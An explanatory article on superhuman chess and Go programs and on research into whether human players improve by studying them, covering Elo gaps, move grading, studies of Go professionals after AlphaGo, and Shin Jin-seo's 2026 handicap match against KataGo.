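# Learning from, deferring to and teaming with superhuman board-game programs

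## Superhuman game programs and how human play is measured

A board-game program is software that plays a game such as chess or Go. Chess players call theirs an engine. A program is superhuman when it is reliably stronger than the best human players at the same game under the same conditions. Chess programs have met that standard for about twenty years and Go programs for about ten. People have kept playing. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that humans played more than a billion chess games online in 2019.

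Board games probably provide the longest record of how people respond to machines that outperform them at a skill they still want to have. Researchers have used this record to study whether people become better players by using the programs, how often they reject a program's move when they disagree with it, and whether a human with a program ever outplays the program alone. These questions are easy to confuse. Someone who scores better with a program's help may have learned nothing, and a team that does far better than its human member alone may still do worse than its program alone.

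### How a program chooses a move

Nearly all strong programs combine search with evaluation. Search goes through possible continuations: the program's moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. Evaluation gives a position a number for who stands better and by how much. The program evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines it has searched, then works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move.

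The number of continuations grows too fast for a complete search. Stockfish, a free program and currently the strongest that runs on ordinary processors, uses a method called alpha-beta search to skip branches that cannot affect its choice of move. Suppose it has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they cannot make that move any better. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines, and that it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap ones.

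For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, adding points for a bishop and subtracting points for an exposed king. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and in 2023 they removed the handwritten rules. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another program, Leela Chess Zero.

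Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned by self-play. AlphaZero started with the rules and an untrained neural network. For a given position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result. A tree search uses both, concentrating on the moves that look promising so far. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, training adjusts the network towards the search's choices and the results of the self-play games. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats without any human games. AlphaZero reached the level of the Stockfish of its day after about four hours on thousands of specialised chips. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

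IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, but one narrow win over six games doesn't establish that programs were reliably better than the best humans, and top players drew three matches against programs on commercially available computers in 2002 and 2003. The results soon became lopsided. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. That November Ruslan Ponomariov won a game against the program Fritz, the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions, and in 2006 the champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a six-game match to Deep Fritz without winning a game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date superhuman chess to 2005 at the latest, which fits these results better than 1997 does. The best Go players stayed ahead of programs until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean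 champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Researchers have since measured how that match affected other professionals.

### Ratings and expected scores

The size of the gap is usually given in Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player whose opponent is rated D points higher, the formula is:

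E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) gives the expected score of a player rated 100 points below an opponent as about 36%, falling to 24% at 200 points below and 15% at 300. Players who score more than expected gain rating points, and those who score less lose them.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives Stockfish a rating of 3642, taken from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group that tests programs against one another. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, according to *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024). The difference is 760 points. Since 10^(760/400) is about 79, Carlsen's expected score at his peak would be about 1/80, or 0.0125 points per game, which is equivalent to one draw and 39 losses in 40 games.

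The figure of 0.0125 is only a rough indication of how hopeless the contest is for Carlsen. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and *Giraffe* (2015) points out that humans and computers have played too few officially rated games to link their two pools. Even among programs, a rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates the same Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. With those ratings in the formula, Carlsen's expected score drops to 0.004 or 0.0009.

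Games this one-sided are also useless for measuring people. By the same calculation, a grandmaster who improves from 2500 to 2600, a big step, raises their expected score per game against the program rated 3641 from 0.0014 to 0.0025, a difference that would take thousands of games to detect. Researchers who want to measure human play with a superhuman program therefore mostly have it grade individual moves.

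### Grading a move

To measure the error in a human's move, the program evaluates the position assuming its own preferred move follows, then evaluates the position after the move the human played. The difference is the loss from the human's move, usually expressed in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Regan and colleagues did this for 726,120 positions from tournaments of 2010 to 2012 and used the average loss per move as their measure of error.

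Centipawns have an awkward property: losing one pawn's worth of advantage matters a lot in a level game and hardly at all in a won one. It makes more sense to count the winning chance lost, meaning the drop in expected score. Regan and colleagues compared Stockfish's evaluations with the results of the human games and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them closely. In its simplest form, with v as the evaluation in centipawns, the curve is:

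expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.0076v))

On this curve, a player who goes from 0 to −100 drops from a winning chance of 0.50 to about 0.32, a loss of 0.18. A player who goes from +500 to +400 drops from about 0.98 to 0.95. Both gave away a pawn, but the first player lost roughly seven times as much winning chance. Move quality in this sense is how much winning chance a move keeps or loses compared with the move a strong program prefers.

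The curve is specific to one program and one group of players, though. Stockfish's evaluations at that time were about 1.5 times larger than those of most other programs. In the same data, a 150-point rating advantage offset a disadvantage of more than a pawn on Stockfish's scale. A "winning chance" is an average over some population of players, so a loss of 0.05 in one study may not equal a loss of 0.05 in another that used a different program or curve.

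A deeper problem is that the measure rewards similarity to the grader. A player who has memorised the program's opening moves will get near-perfect grades for them without working anything out at the board, while one who picks the program's third choice because it is hard for a human opponent to answer will lose marks, even if that move wins more games. *Game Intelligence* (2023), which analysed over a million moves from elite tournaments, has an example of the second case. Its index of distance from the program's choices is 0.66 for Carlsen, 0.71 for Kasparov and 0.75 for Bobby Fischer, so Fischer does worst of the three. On a score that also reflects their opponents' mistakes, the three are nearly level, with Fischer slightly ahead. Fischer's moves apparently led opponents to make more mistakes, which a comparison with the program's choices alone does not measure.

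This matters most in studies of learning. If players train with a program and are then graded with the same program, their grades can rise because they play more like it, even if they don't win more. Researchers can check for this by grading the games with a second program. Regan and colleagues used four programs and found with each that human error grew as positions became more one-sided, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to any one program. But the second program has to be independent of the first. Stockfish now learns from positions that a Leela network has scored, so agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence than it would have been ten years ago.

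Human play can also be measured by results against other people. These results don't depend on a program's evaluation of moves, but the ratings based on them are relative. If every player in a pool learned the same amount from the programs, everyone would play better and nobody's rating would change. Grading moves with a program can detect this general improvement, and game results can confirm that one group has pulled ahead of another. A convincing study of learning would use both measures.

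### Four ways of using a program

People use superhuman game programs as opponents, advisers during a game, analysts after it, and teammates. Evidence about one of these uses supports very few conclusions about the others.

A full-strength program makes a poor opponent, for the reasons just given, so people usually play against weakened versions. The standard way to weaken a program is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish with different depth limits and found that the stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of human players at almost every level, including weak players. A shallow Stockfish plays badly in different ways from a weak human. Players could well learn to exploit its particular weaknesses, so the relevant evidence of learning is how they later perform against other people.

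As an analyst, the program reviews a finished game. On Lichess, a free chess site, it shows the player how good each move was, how much advantage it gained or lost, and what the best move would have been. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 people on the site over five years. Players requested this analysis for 15% of games, and 29% of people requested it at least once in their first 50 games. The most common number of requests was zero. People who request analysis may already be keener or stronger than those who don't, and a study has to account for this self-selection bias before crediting the program with players' improvement.

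A program acting as an adviser shows its move before the player has committed to one. Measuring the effect of this advice requires knowing what the player would have done without it. A player who sees the program's move and plays it may have deferred to the program or may have been planning that move anyway. In positions where only one move avoids immediate disaster, almost any competent player will agree with the program. In a cleaner design, players choose a move, see the advice, and then choose again.

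When a human teams up with one or more programs, they play as one side and the human picks the move. Chess players call this a centaur team. In the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, the humans could consult several programs at once but kept the final say. To the player, this may feel the same as having an adviser, but the team has to be measured against its program playing alone. Without program-only games, a study cannot show whether the human helped.

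### Help, retained skill and teamwork

Two pairs of terms keep these comparisons apart. Assisted performance is how well someone plays while a program's help is available. Retained skill is how well they play after the help is taken away, preferably on positions they haven't seen before. Then there is augmentation, the gain of the human with the program over the human alone, and synergy, the gain of the human with the program over whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, set out the second pair for experiments on AI assistance generally, and Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write it as two subtractions:

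augmentation = team − human alone

synergy = team − the better of human alone and program alone

Here is an invented case. A player and a program work through sets of equally difficult chess positions, marked out of 100.

| Who plays | Score |
|---|---|
| Human alone, before any help | 40 |
| Human with the program's advice | 85 |
| Program alone | 95 |
| Human alone, a month later | 42 |

Augmentation is 85 − 40 = 45 points, so the player's score more than doubles with the program's help. But synergy is 85 − 95 = −10, so the human made the program's play worse. Retained skill is 42, so the player's own chess has improved by two points at most.

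Experiments outside board games also tend to find large augmentation with negative synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They report effects as g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Augmentation averaged g = 0.53 and synergy g = −0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so over nine-tenths could not have shown whether there was synergy. The pooled figures also do not measure what people could still do once the AI was gone.

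Augmentation takes almost no effort when the program is far stronger than its user. If the player in the table had simply copied every suggestion, the team would have scored 95, for an augmentation of 55 and a synergy of zero, and the player would quite possibly have learned nothing. With a single program, synergy is positive only if the human sometimes departs from the program's moves and those departures gain more than they lose.

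## Whether professional Go players improved after AlphaGo

Professional Go players are one of the better tests of retained skill. They play their official games without a program's help, archives hold many decades of their moves, and superhuman Go programs arrived abruptly. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Black moves first, so White gets compensation points, called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5.

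AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol on March 15, 2016. DeepMind never released the program, so other players could study only its games. On October 25, 2017, the open-source program Leela Zero came out, and professionals could then analyse any position on their own computers. This 19-month gap matters for determining what caused any improvement.

### Decision quality from 1950 to 2021

The largest study is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, an open-source superhuman program. They took only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the learning there. KataGo generated 10,000 game patterns for each move, about 58 billion in all, to estimate the win rate after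 the human's move and after its own choice. The score for a move is the Decision Quality Index (DQI), with win rates in percent:

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

A player who picks KataGo's move scores 100. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the score is 97.

Shin and colleagues estimated the trend in quality of play from each player's median score for each year. They controlled for fixed differences between players so that the trend would not rise merely because stronger players joined the sample. Quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose after 2016–17. The researchers had expected more improvement in the earlier period.

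They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in the archive, then subtracting its move number from 60. A game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50, and one that becomes new at move 20 scores 40. Because the archive keeps growing, games should take longer to become new and scores should drift down. Instead, scores rose sharply after 2016–17, which means players were leaving familiar sequences earlier.

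Finally, a regression on all the moves compared novel moves with ordinary ones before and after the programs arrived, controlling for the player and the move number. Its coefficients give the following averages, in percentage points of win rate relative to ordinary moves before the programs arrived.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

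Ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11. The standard errors are about 0.02, so neither change is plausibly due to chance. Novel moves used to be clearly worse than ordinary ones and are now nearly as good.

The title's claim that decisions improved "by increasing novelty" is much less well supported than the improvement itself. The study counts one novel move per game, so roughly one in 60 moves in the sample is novel. The extra gain of 0.51 points for these moves therefore adds less than 0.01 to an average improvement of about 0.6. A new idea in the opening might also make the moves that follow it easier to find, but this regression would not pick that up. Shin and colleagues (2023) leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

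Another team, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals and also found that move quality rose after the first public release of a Go program.

### Nineteen months without a visible change

The 2023 study treats 2016 and 2017 as one event, but the earlier *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) separates them. It uses about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Leela Zero graded the moves. The paper's measure, the Human-AI Gap, is the win rate after the program's move minus the win rate after the human's, which is the 2023 study's formula without the 100. The average gap was 3.49 percentage points per move and the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounts for much of the loss.

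The study compared three periods: before AlphaGo's match, between the match and the release of Leela Zero, and after the release. The gap barely changed in the middle period but fell markedly in the last, mostly in the first 50 moves of the game.

Their explanation is that players learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone and a lot once they could see the reasons behind a program's moves. AlphaGo's published games contained only the moves, and professionals argued heatedly about the reasons for them. An analysis tool built on Leela Zero marks several promising moves, gives a win probability for each, and shows how play would probably continue. A professional who disagrees can try another move and see how much it lowers the win probability and how the program would exploit it.

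We can't establish this from dates alone, because other things could have changed in Korean Go in late 2017. Shin and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for players who lacked access to the programs. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and professionals on a base had little time and no powerful computer. The researchers compared how much the gap changed for these players and for the rest. After open-source programs appeared, the players with access improved by 0.278 points per move more than the soldiers (standard error 0.094). To check whether military service itself hurt people's play, the researchers ran a similar comparison for players who served in 2015, before these programs were available, and found no significant difference.

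This is the best causal evidence in either paper. It makes a general drift in playing standards an unlikely explanation, because that should have affected soldiers too. It also counts somewhat against the idea that losing to a machine simply shocked professionals into working harder, since a shock should have had some effect within 19 months.

It is weaker evidence that players needed to see the program's reasoning. For the period between AlphaGo's match and Leela Zero, the same comparison gives an improvement of 0.076 points (standard error 0.133). The 95% interval runs from a deterioration of about 0.18 to an improvement of 0.34. It includes both zero and the later estimate of 0.278, so the data don't establish whether AlphaGo's games had an effect, or whether any effect was smaller than the later one.

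AlphaGo and Leela Zero also differed in at least three ways besides the explanations. Leela Zero could analyse a player's own games, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. Players could also practise against Leela Zero at any hour. And it came later, when professionals had already had a year and a half to adjust to the first shock. DeepMind did not publish 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself until May 2017, five months before Leela Zero, which left little time for anyone to absorb them. A player given a million of AlphaGo's moves without commentary might have improved as well, but nobody tested this.

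The soldiers are an imperfect comparison, too, because they lost most contact with other professionals at the same time as they lost access to programs. Losing that contact may have mattered little in 2015. But in 2018, when openings were changing quickly, a civilian player could have learned the new moves from opponents and training partners without using a program. The comparison therefore measures the value of being among other professionals during this change as well as the value of personal access to programs, and the two together are probably worth more than personal access alone.

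The 2020 paper graded players with Leela Zero, whose release marks the start of the improvement, so part of the rise may only show that players' moves became more like Leela Zero's. Shin and colleagues did find that winners had smaller gaps than losers, so the measure is related to winning. The 2023 study also found the improvement when it graded players with KataGo. But both programs learned by self-play and may well rate the same opening moves highly, even where humans have no particular need to adopt them.

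### The argument that little has changed

In September 2025 the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale used the 2023 study's own data to reject its conclusion in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. The player accepts that the DQI roughly measures what it should and that it rose, but objects that the rise was in the first 60 moves, which are rarely decisive in a full game of around 240. Players spend most of those moves on joseki, standard corner sequences that every professional knows by heart. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

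On this reading, professionals have replaced their memorised sequences with better ones and play the rest of the game as before.

Shin and colleagues had already tested in several ways whether memory could explain the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game no longer matches any in the archive, and in replies to moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, as if these had existed before 2016.

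The objection to these tests is that they treat the board as a whole, which suits chess better than Go. In the opening, the corners of a Go board are largely independent, and players memorise sequences for each corner separately. Tuesdaybornwhale describes a practice game that by move 7 no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000, though both players were still following memorised sequences at move 36. A position's absence from the database is therefore no evidence that the players have stopped relying on memory. The test that excludes KataGo's first choice has a similar weakness, because an opening position often has more than ten moves that are about equally good, and professionals know many of them.

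This is a strong objection to the memory tests but a weaker one to the claim that professionals improved. A player who memorises a better sequence at home and plays it unaided in a tournament has retained something, even if they cannot explain it. Whether professionals improved depends mainly on how much the better openings are worth and whether their play after the opening also got better.

An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move isn't trivial, because games contain many moves and other differences on the same scale are small too. In the 2020 data, winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move over roughly the first 150 moves and losers 3.88, a difference of 0.45. The same paper describes a 13-year-old professional who secretly used a program in an online tournament game in September 2020 and later confessed. Her average loss over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game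 and 2.35 in her 51 others, a difference of 1.33. The profession-wide improvement in the opening is nearly half of what she gained by cheating. These comparisons are rough, because the paper's figures come from a different grader and from different stretches of the game.

The gain also looks large when added up over the first 60 moves, of which each player makes 30. By KataGo's estimate, a professional playing an average opening from the years after AlphaGo against an average opening from before would gain about 18 percentage points of win rate (30 moves × 0.6 points per move).

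The improvement in the opening looks much smaller when measured in territory. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, lowering komi from 7.5 to 6.5 reduces White's win rate on an empty board from 60% to 44%. A single point of territory makes a difference of 16 percentage points because the program's estimate assumes that both sides will play extremely well from then on. Humans have around 180 moves left in which to make mistakes, many of which lose more than a point. The whole improvement in the opening is worth between one and two points, which a human opponent has plenty of opportunities to win back.

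The yearly line was still rising after 2016, so the improvement by 2021 was probably larger than the average for the whole period. However, the graphs follow each player's median move, so they show that typical opening moves got better but give little information about whether players make fewer serious mistakes.

The graphs in the 2023 study stop at move 60, so they don't show what happened later in the game. The 2020 paper found no visible reduction in the gap for moves 51 to 140, which supports the critique. But players could have improved slightly in the middle game while their measured gap stayed the same. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games will be close at move 51, and the same errors after that will lower the win rate more than before, because errors change it most in level positions. Measuring the loss in points of territory, which KataGo can estimate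 directly, would largely avoid this problem.

The 66 years in which the DQI stayed flat are hard to interpret. Professionals were studying openings full-time, so it would be surprising if they had learned nothing. If the DQI missed real progress before 2016, it may partly measure how closely a player's style resembles a modern program's, and part of the later rise would then reflect a change in style. Alternatively, human opening theory may really have made no overall progress until programs arrived, in which case the gain of one or two points is impressive by historical standards.

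The critique is right that the data show no general improvement in professional play, and that the gain in the opening is small compared with what players lose later in the game. But "minimal impact" understates the change in the opening, which is clear and larger than any in the previous 66 years.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean who has been ranked first in the world for several years, played a serious match against a program in July 2026. He belongs to the generation that trained with these programs. The website Live in the Future gives his rating as 3,697, 157 points above Lee Sedol's in 2016, and attributes the entire difference to AI. By the Elo formula, a 157-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 71% for the higher-rated player. But the two ratings come from player pools ten years apart, and Shin might have been better than Lee without any program.

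Press reports have also given Shin Jin-seo an agreement rate of 37.5%, against an average of 28.5% for professionals. These figures suggest that he plays more like the program than his rivals do, but they can't be compared directly with those in the 2023 study. The professionals in that study matched KataGo on about 40% of moves, although most of them had played before superhuman programs existed. Their rate is higher than Shin's because the study counted only the first 60 moves, when it is easier to match a program. An agreement rate means little unless we know which moves were counted, which program chose the preferred move and how long it searched.

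The match consisted of three games in Seoul. Because nobody expected a human to have a chance in an even game, Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap, which meant he took Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. KataGo got half a point of komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, put Shin's advantage at about 18 or 18.5 points.

The time limits also favoured the human. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou daily, Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking. The only available description of the hardware, in DoNews' machine-written news brief *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards. If that is correct, KataGo ran on equipment that a keen amateur could buy.

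Shin Jin-seo lost the first game on July 17, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, Segye Ilbo). KataGo's second move was a strange approach to a corner. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that the program was set up to exploit him, so he played too cautiously. He then felt obliged to make up for his caution and started a fight in the centre, where humans usually lose to programs.

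In the second game, two days later, Shin Jin-seo steered the opening into the flying dagger, an enormous and notoriously difficult joseki. *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026), a column in the Korean Financial News, reports that he had worked on his strategy for more than a month. The joseki fills much of one corner, leaving a program less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorised the correct answers from KataGo. The program searched the position as a difficult new fight, with no information that its opponent already knew the correct moves. KataGo later recovered enough that Shin thought for a while he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

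The third game, on July 21, was quieter. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, describes a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle. He won by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1.

### The remaining gap

KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. That figure holds only if Black plays as well as KataGo for the rest of the game, which humans don't. Morse says that FineArt, another superhuman program, gives professionals the same two-stone handicap in casual online games and wins about 90% of them. Those games allow only a minute per move. Most of the gap between the 99% estimate and the professionals' win rate of about 10% comes from the advantage they lose during play.

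Against that background, two wins out of three are remarkable. If Shin Jin-seo had a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two of three about 3% of the time. His chance was probably well above that, given his strength, his five hours and his preparation. But with only three games, a 2–1 result is compatible with any winning chance between about 9% and 99%, so we can't tell whether two stones is too much help for him or slightly too little.

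The margin in the third game is weak evidence that he could have played KataGo nearly level without a handicap. He began about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only 7 points to KataGo, close to the fair komi of around 7.5. Morse mentions the inference that he could have held his own in an even game, but doesn't believe it. A player who is far ahead can keep the position simple, avoid fights and give up a point here and there for safety. In an even game he would have no lead to protect and would have to fight at some point, and he lost the first game by fighting.

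KataGo could also have been harder to beat. It has a handicap mode, trained on games between a copy that searches more possible continuations and a copy that searches fewer. In this mode it plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to answer, even if they would be unsound against an equal. Morse says that the organisers turned some of these features down, which makes the program less likely to complicate the game when it is 18 points behind.

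KataGo is still stronger on equal terms. The match suggests that the best human, with hours to think and a month to prepare, is around two stones weaker than KataGo playing at 20 seconds a move on modest hardware. The one or two points that professionals have gained in the opening since AlphaGo are small compared with an 18-point handicap. The match can't show how much the programs improved Shin Jin-seo's play, because no player from before 2016 ever faced KataGo under these rules. The flying dagger in the second game is a clear example of a sequence he learned from a program and could still use without its help, but it is only one sequence in one corner.

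Morse has heard that the sponsors want to repeat the match every year against the top-ranked player. They may let KataGo calculate during the human's turns, switch on its handicap mode, or reduce the handicap if the human keeps winning. An annual series with published hardware and settings would measure the gap far better than three games can.

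## What players took from the programs: memorised moves or understanding

Professionals could have improved their openings through different kinds of learning. A player can memorise a sequence and reproduce it when the same position comes up. They can copy a type of move they have often seen the program make and use it in new positions that look similar. Or they can understand what a move achieves, and therefore when it stops being good.

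AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol illustrates the difference between memorising a move and understanding it. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn as children that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players suspected the operator of a mistake, and says that such moves are now part of Go knowledge. Replaying the game up to move 37 takes only memory, but a player who tries fifth-line shoulder hits in their own games without knowing why the move worked for AlphaGo will sometimes play them where they are bad.

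Memorised sequences help only in positions the player has studied, so they should improve the opening and do little for the rest of the game. If players also do better late in the game, or on puzzles they have never seen, they must have learned at least a pattern. It is harder to tell whether they also understand why the moves work, because patterns and understanding both help in new positions that resemble the old ones. The cleanest test would use pairs of positions that look alike, but where the program's idea works in only one. A player who relies on the pattern would play the idea in both. Researchers have mostly had to rely on cruder evidence.

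### How far into the game the improvement reaches

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown for Go. It is the final version of the study of about 750,000 moves mentioned in the previous section, and it covers 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. The main results use only the first 30 moves of each game, evaluated with Leela Zero. Before superhuman programs became available, players' moves lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate compared with Leela Zero's choice. After they became available, the average loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

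Choi and colleagues date the change from February 2017, when an update made Leela, a forerunner of Leela Zero, the first public program to outplay the best humans. They estimate by regression that the improvement was only about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the update and grew by 0.116 points a quarter, to about 1.3 points at the end of 2019. This roughly fits Shin and colleagues' finding that little changed before late 2017.

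The researchers compared players under 27 with older ones to see how far into the game the learning reached. They used age because they had no records of who used the programs, and younger players probably used them more. The younger group improved by 0.203 points per move more than the older group over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 more over the first 180.

A rough estimate from these two figures suggests that the younger players' extra learning hardly shows after move 30. Over each player's 15 moves in the opening, an extra 0.203 points per move comes to 3.0 points. Over the 90 moves each player makes by move 180, an extra 0.050 points per move comes to 4.5. That leaves 1.5 points for the 75 moves after the opening, or 0.02 per move, a tenth of the gain per move in the opening. The estimate ignores games that ended before move 180, and it concerns the younger players' lead rather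 than everyone's improvement. It is also affected by the problem discussed earlier, that better openings make for closer games, in which later mistakes matter more.

Choi and colleagues attribute the large gains in the opening to uncertainty. With few stones on the board, players have the most options and are least able to judge them, so they have the most to learn from a program. But the opening is the only part of the game that recurs often enough to memorise, so memorisation would also produce large gains there. The two explanations make different predictions about a middle game that was unusually open and hard to judge. Players should still do better there if they had understood the program's play, but not if they had only memorised its moves.

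### Evidence of copying

Players' agreement with Leela Zero also rose. Younger players' agreement with its first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but their agreement with any of its top five moves rose by only 1.8 points more. On balance, about 40% of the younger players' extra agreement with the first choice therefore came from positions where they would otherwise have played another of the top five. Switching from one good move to another gains little win rate and looks more like copying than better judgement, although a player who fully understood the position would also prefer the best move. The results are harder to interpret because South Korea's national team had trained with Leela Zero, the same program the study used to grade moves.

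Choi and colleagues also found a fall in serious mistakes, but memorising a sound opening would be enough to produce it. They defined an error as any move that lowered the player's win probability by at least 10 points. Errors fell by 33.7%, and the largest drop in each game shrank by 21.9%. But over the whole period, players averaged only 0.13 errors per game, and the largest drop averaged 5.66 points. Those figures are far too low for complete games, so they evidently describe the first 30 moves too. Each player made about one fewer error every 18 games.

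Move quality improved most clearly when two younger players met, and less when two older players did. Choi and colleagues take this as more evidence that players learned from programs. It also fits memorisation, because a prepared sequence continues only as long as both players follow it. Someone who understood the moves should do at least as well when the opponent departs from the sequence.

Almost all players improved, with those in the bottom fifth by skill cutting their losses by up to 49% and those in the top tenth by up to 45%. Anyone willing to study can memorise sequences, but the strongest players would be expected to learn more from a program's long variations. The similar gains therefore point towards copying, but only slightly, because weaker players had more room to improve. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where professionals adopted the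 programs more slowly. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, but little evidence of whether players memorised moves or understood them.

Game results are consistent with players having learned more than memorised moves. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–16 and 58.5% in 2017–19. In a regression with controls, their chance of winning rose by 2.4 points, and better opening moves accounted for only 18.9% of that rise. The rest could come from skills that don't show in the opening. However, in a quarter of the sample the player was under 20, an age when professionals are still improving with or without a program.

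Accounts from people in the game mostly suggest that players copy the programs' moves. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences and then replaced some with its own. He says professionals studied the new sequences, which became the norm in top-level competition. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* summarises a February 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review, whose reporter found that players in Seoul try to reproduce AI moves as closely as possible and that their openings have become more alike. Riedl and Bogert found a similar narrowing of openings among online chess players.

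Shin Jin-seo's account, which Choi and colleagues quote, is more ambiguous. He said in 2021 that replaying a finished game with colleagues to find the mistakes had become "almost meaningless", because the program gives the win probability of every move. Players can see from these probabilities which move is better, but not why. However, he had also described studying how the program responds in other positions, as someone looking for a reason would.

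Shin and colleagues (2020) believe that this kind of exploration made the difference because it let players see the reasoning behind a move. A commenter on the essayist Henrik Karlsson's blog offers a simpler explanation. The commenter says that seeing how the program refutes one's own idea helps a great deal, but that it may work by quickly supplying many good examples, so that the player gets better at recognising patterns. On that view, a player can study a program's explanations for years and gain mostly better intuition. This seems plausible, and it would explain why access to a program improved play without players needing a deep understanding.

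### Leaving more of the board unsettled

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals' middle game has changed, which suggests that they learned more than openings from the programs. The paper measures how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, which it calls tension.

The researchers first have KataGo estimate who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. They then divide the board into groups (connected stones of one colour) and contested zones (empty areas whose owner is still uncertain). Next they place a stone on a random empty point and run KataGo again. If the extra stone changes the estimated ownership around two groups at once, the groups are linked. The link is stronger when both estimates change a lot, when the groups are close together, and when they have few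 adjacent empty points left, which makes them easier to capture. Links between a group and a zone work similarly, except that they are stronger when the zone is larger and when the group has more contact with open space. The researchers average the results over several random stones to get a matrix of link strengths.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, and it grows when many parts of the board are strongly linked. Suppose there are four groups and every link has strength 1. If the groups form two separate pairs, the tension is 1, and a player can deal with each fight separately. If every group is linked to the other three, the tension is 3, and a move in one fight affects all the others.

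Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves for professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than those of 2000–2015, and only slightly less than Leela Zero's around the middle-game peak. Because tension is highest in the middle game, this is the best evidence that the programs' influence goes beyond the opening.

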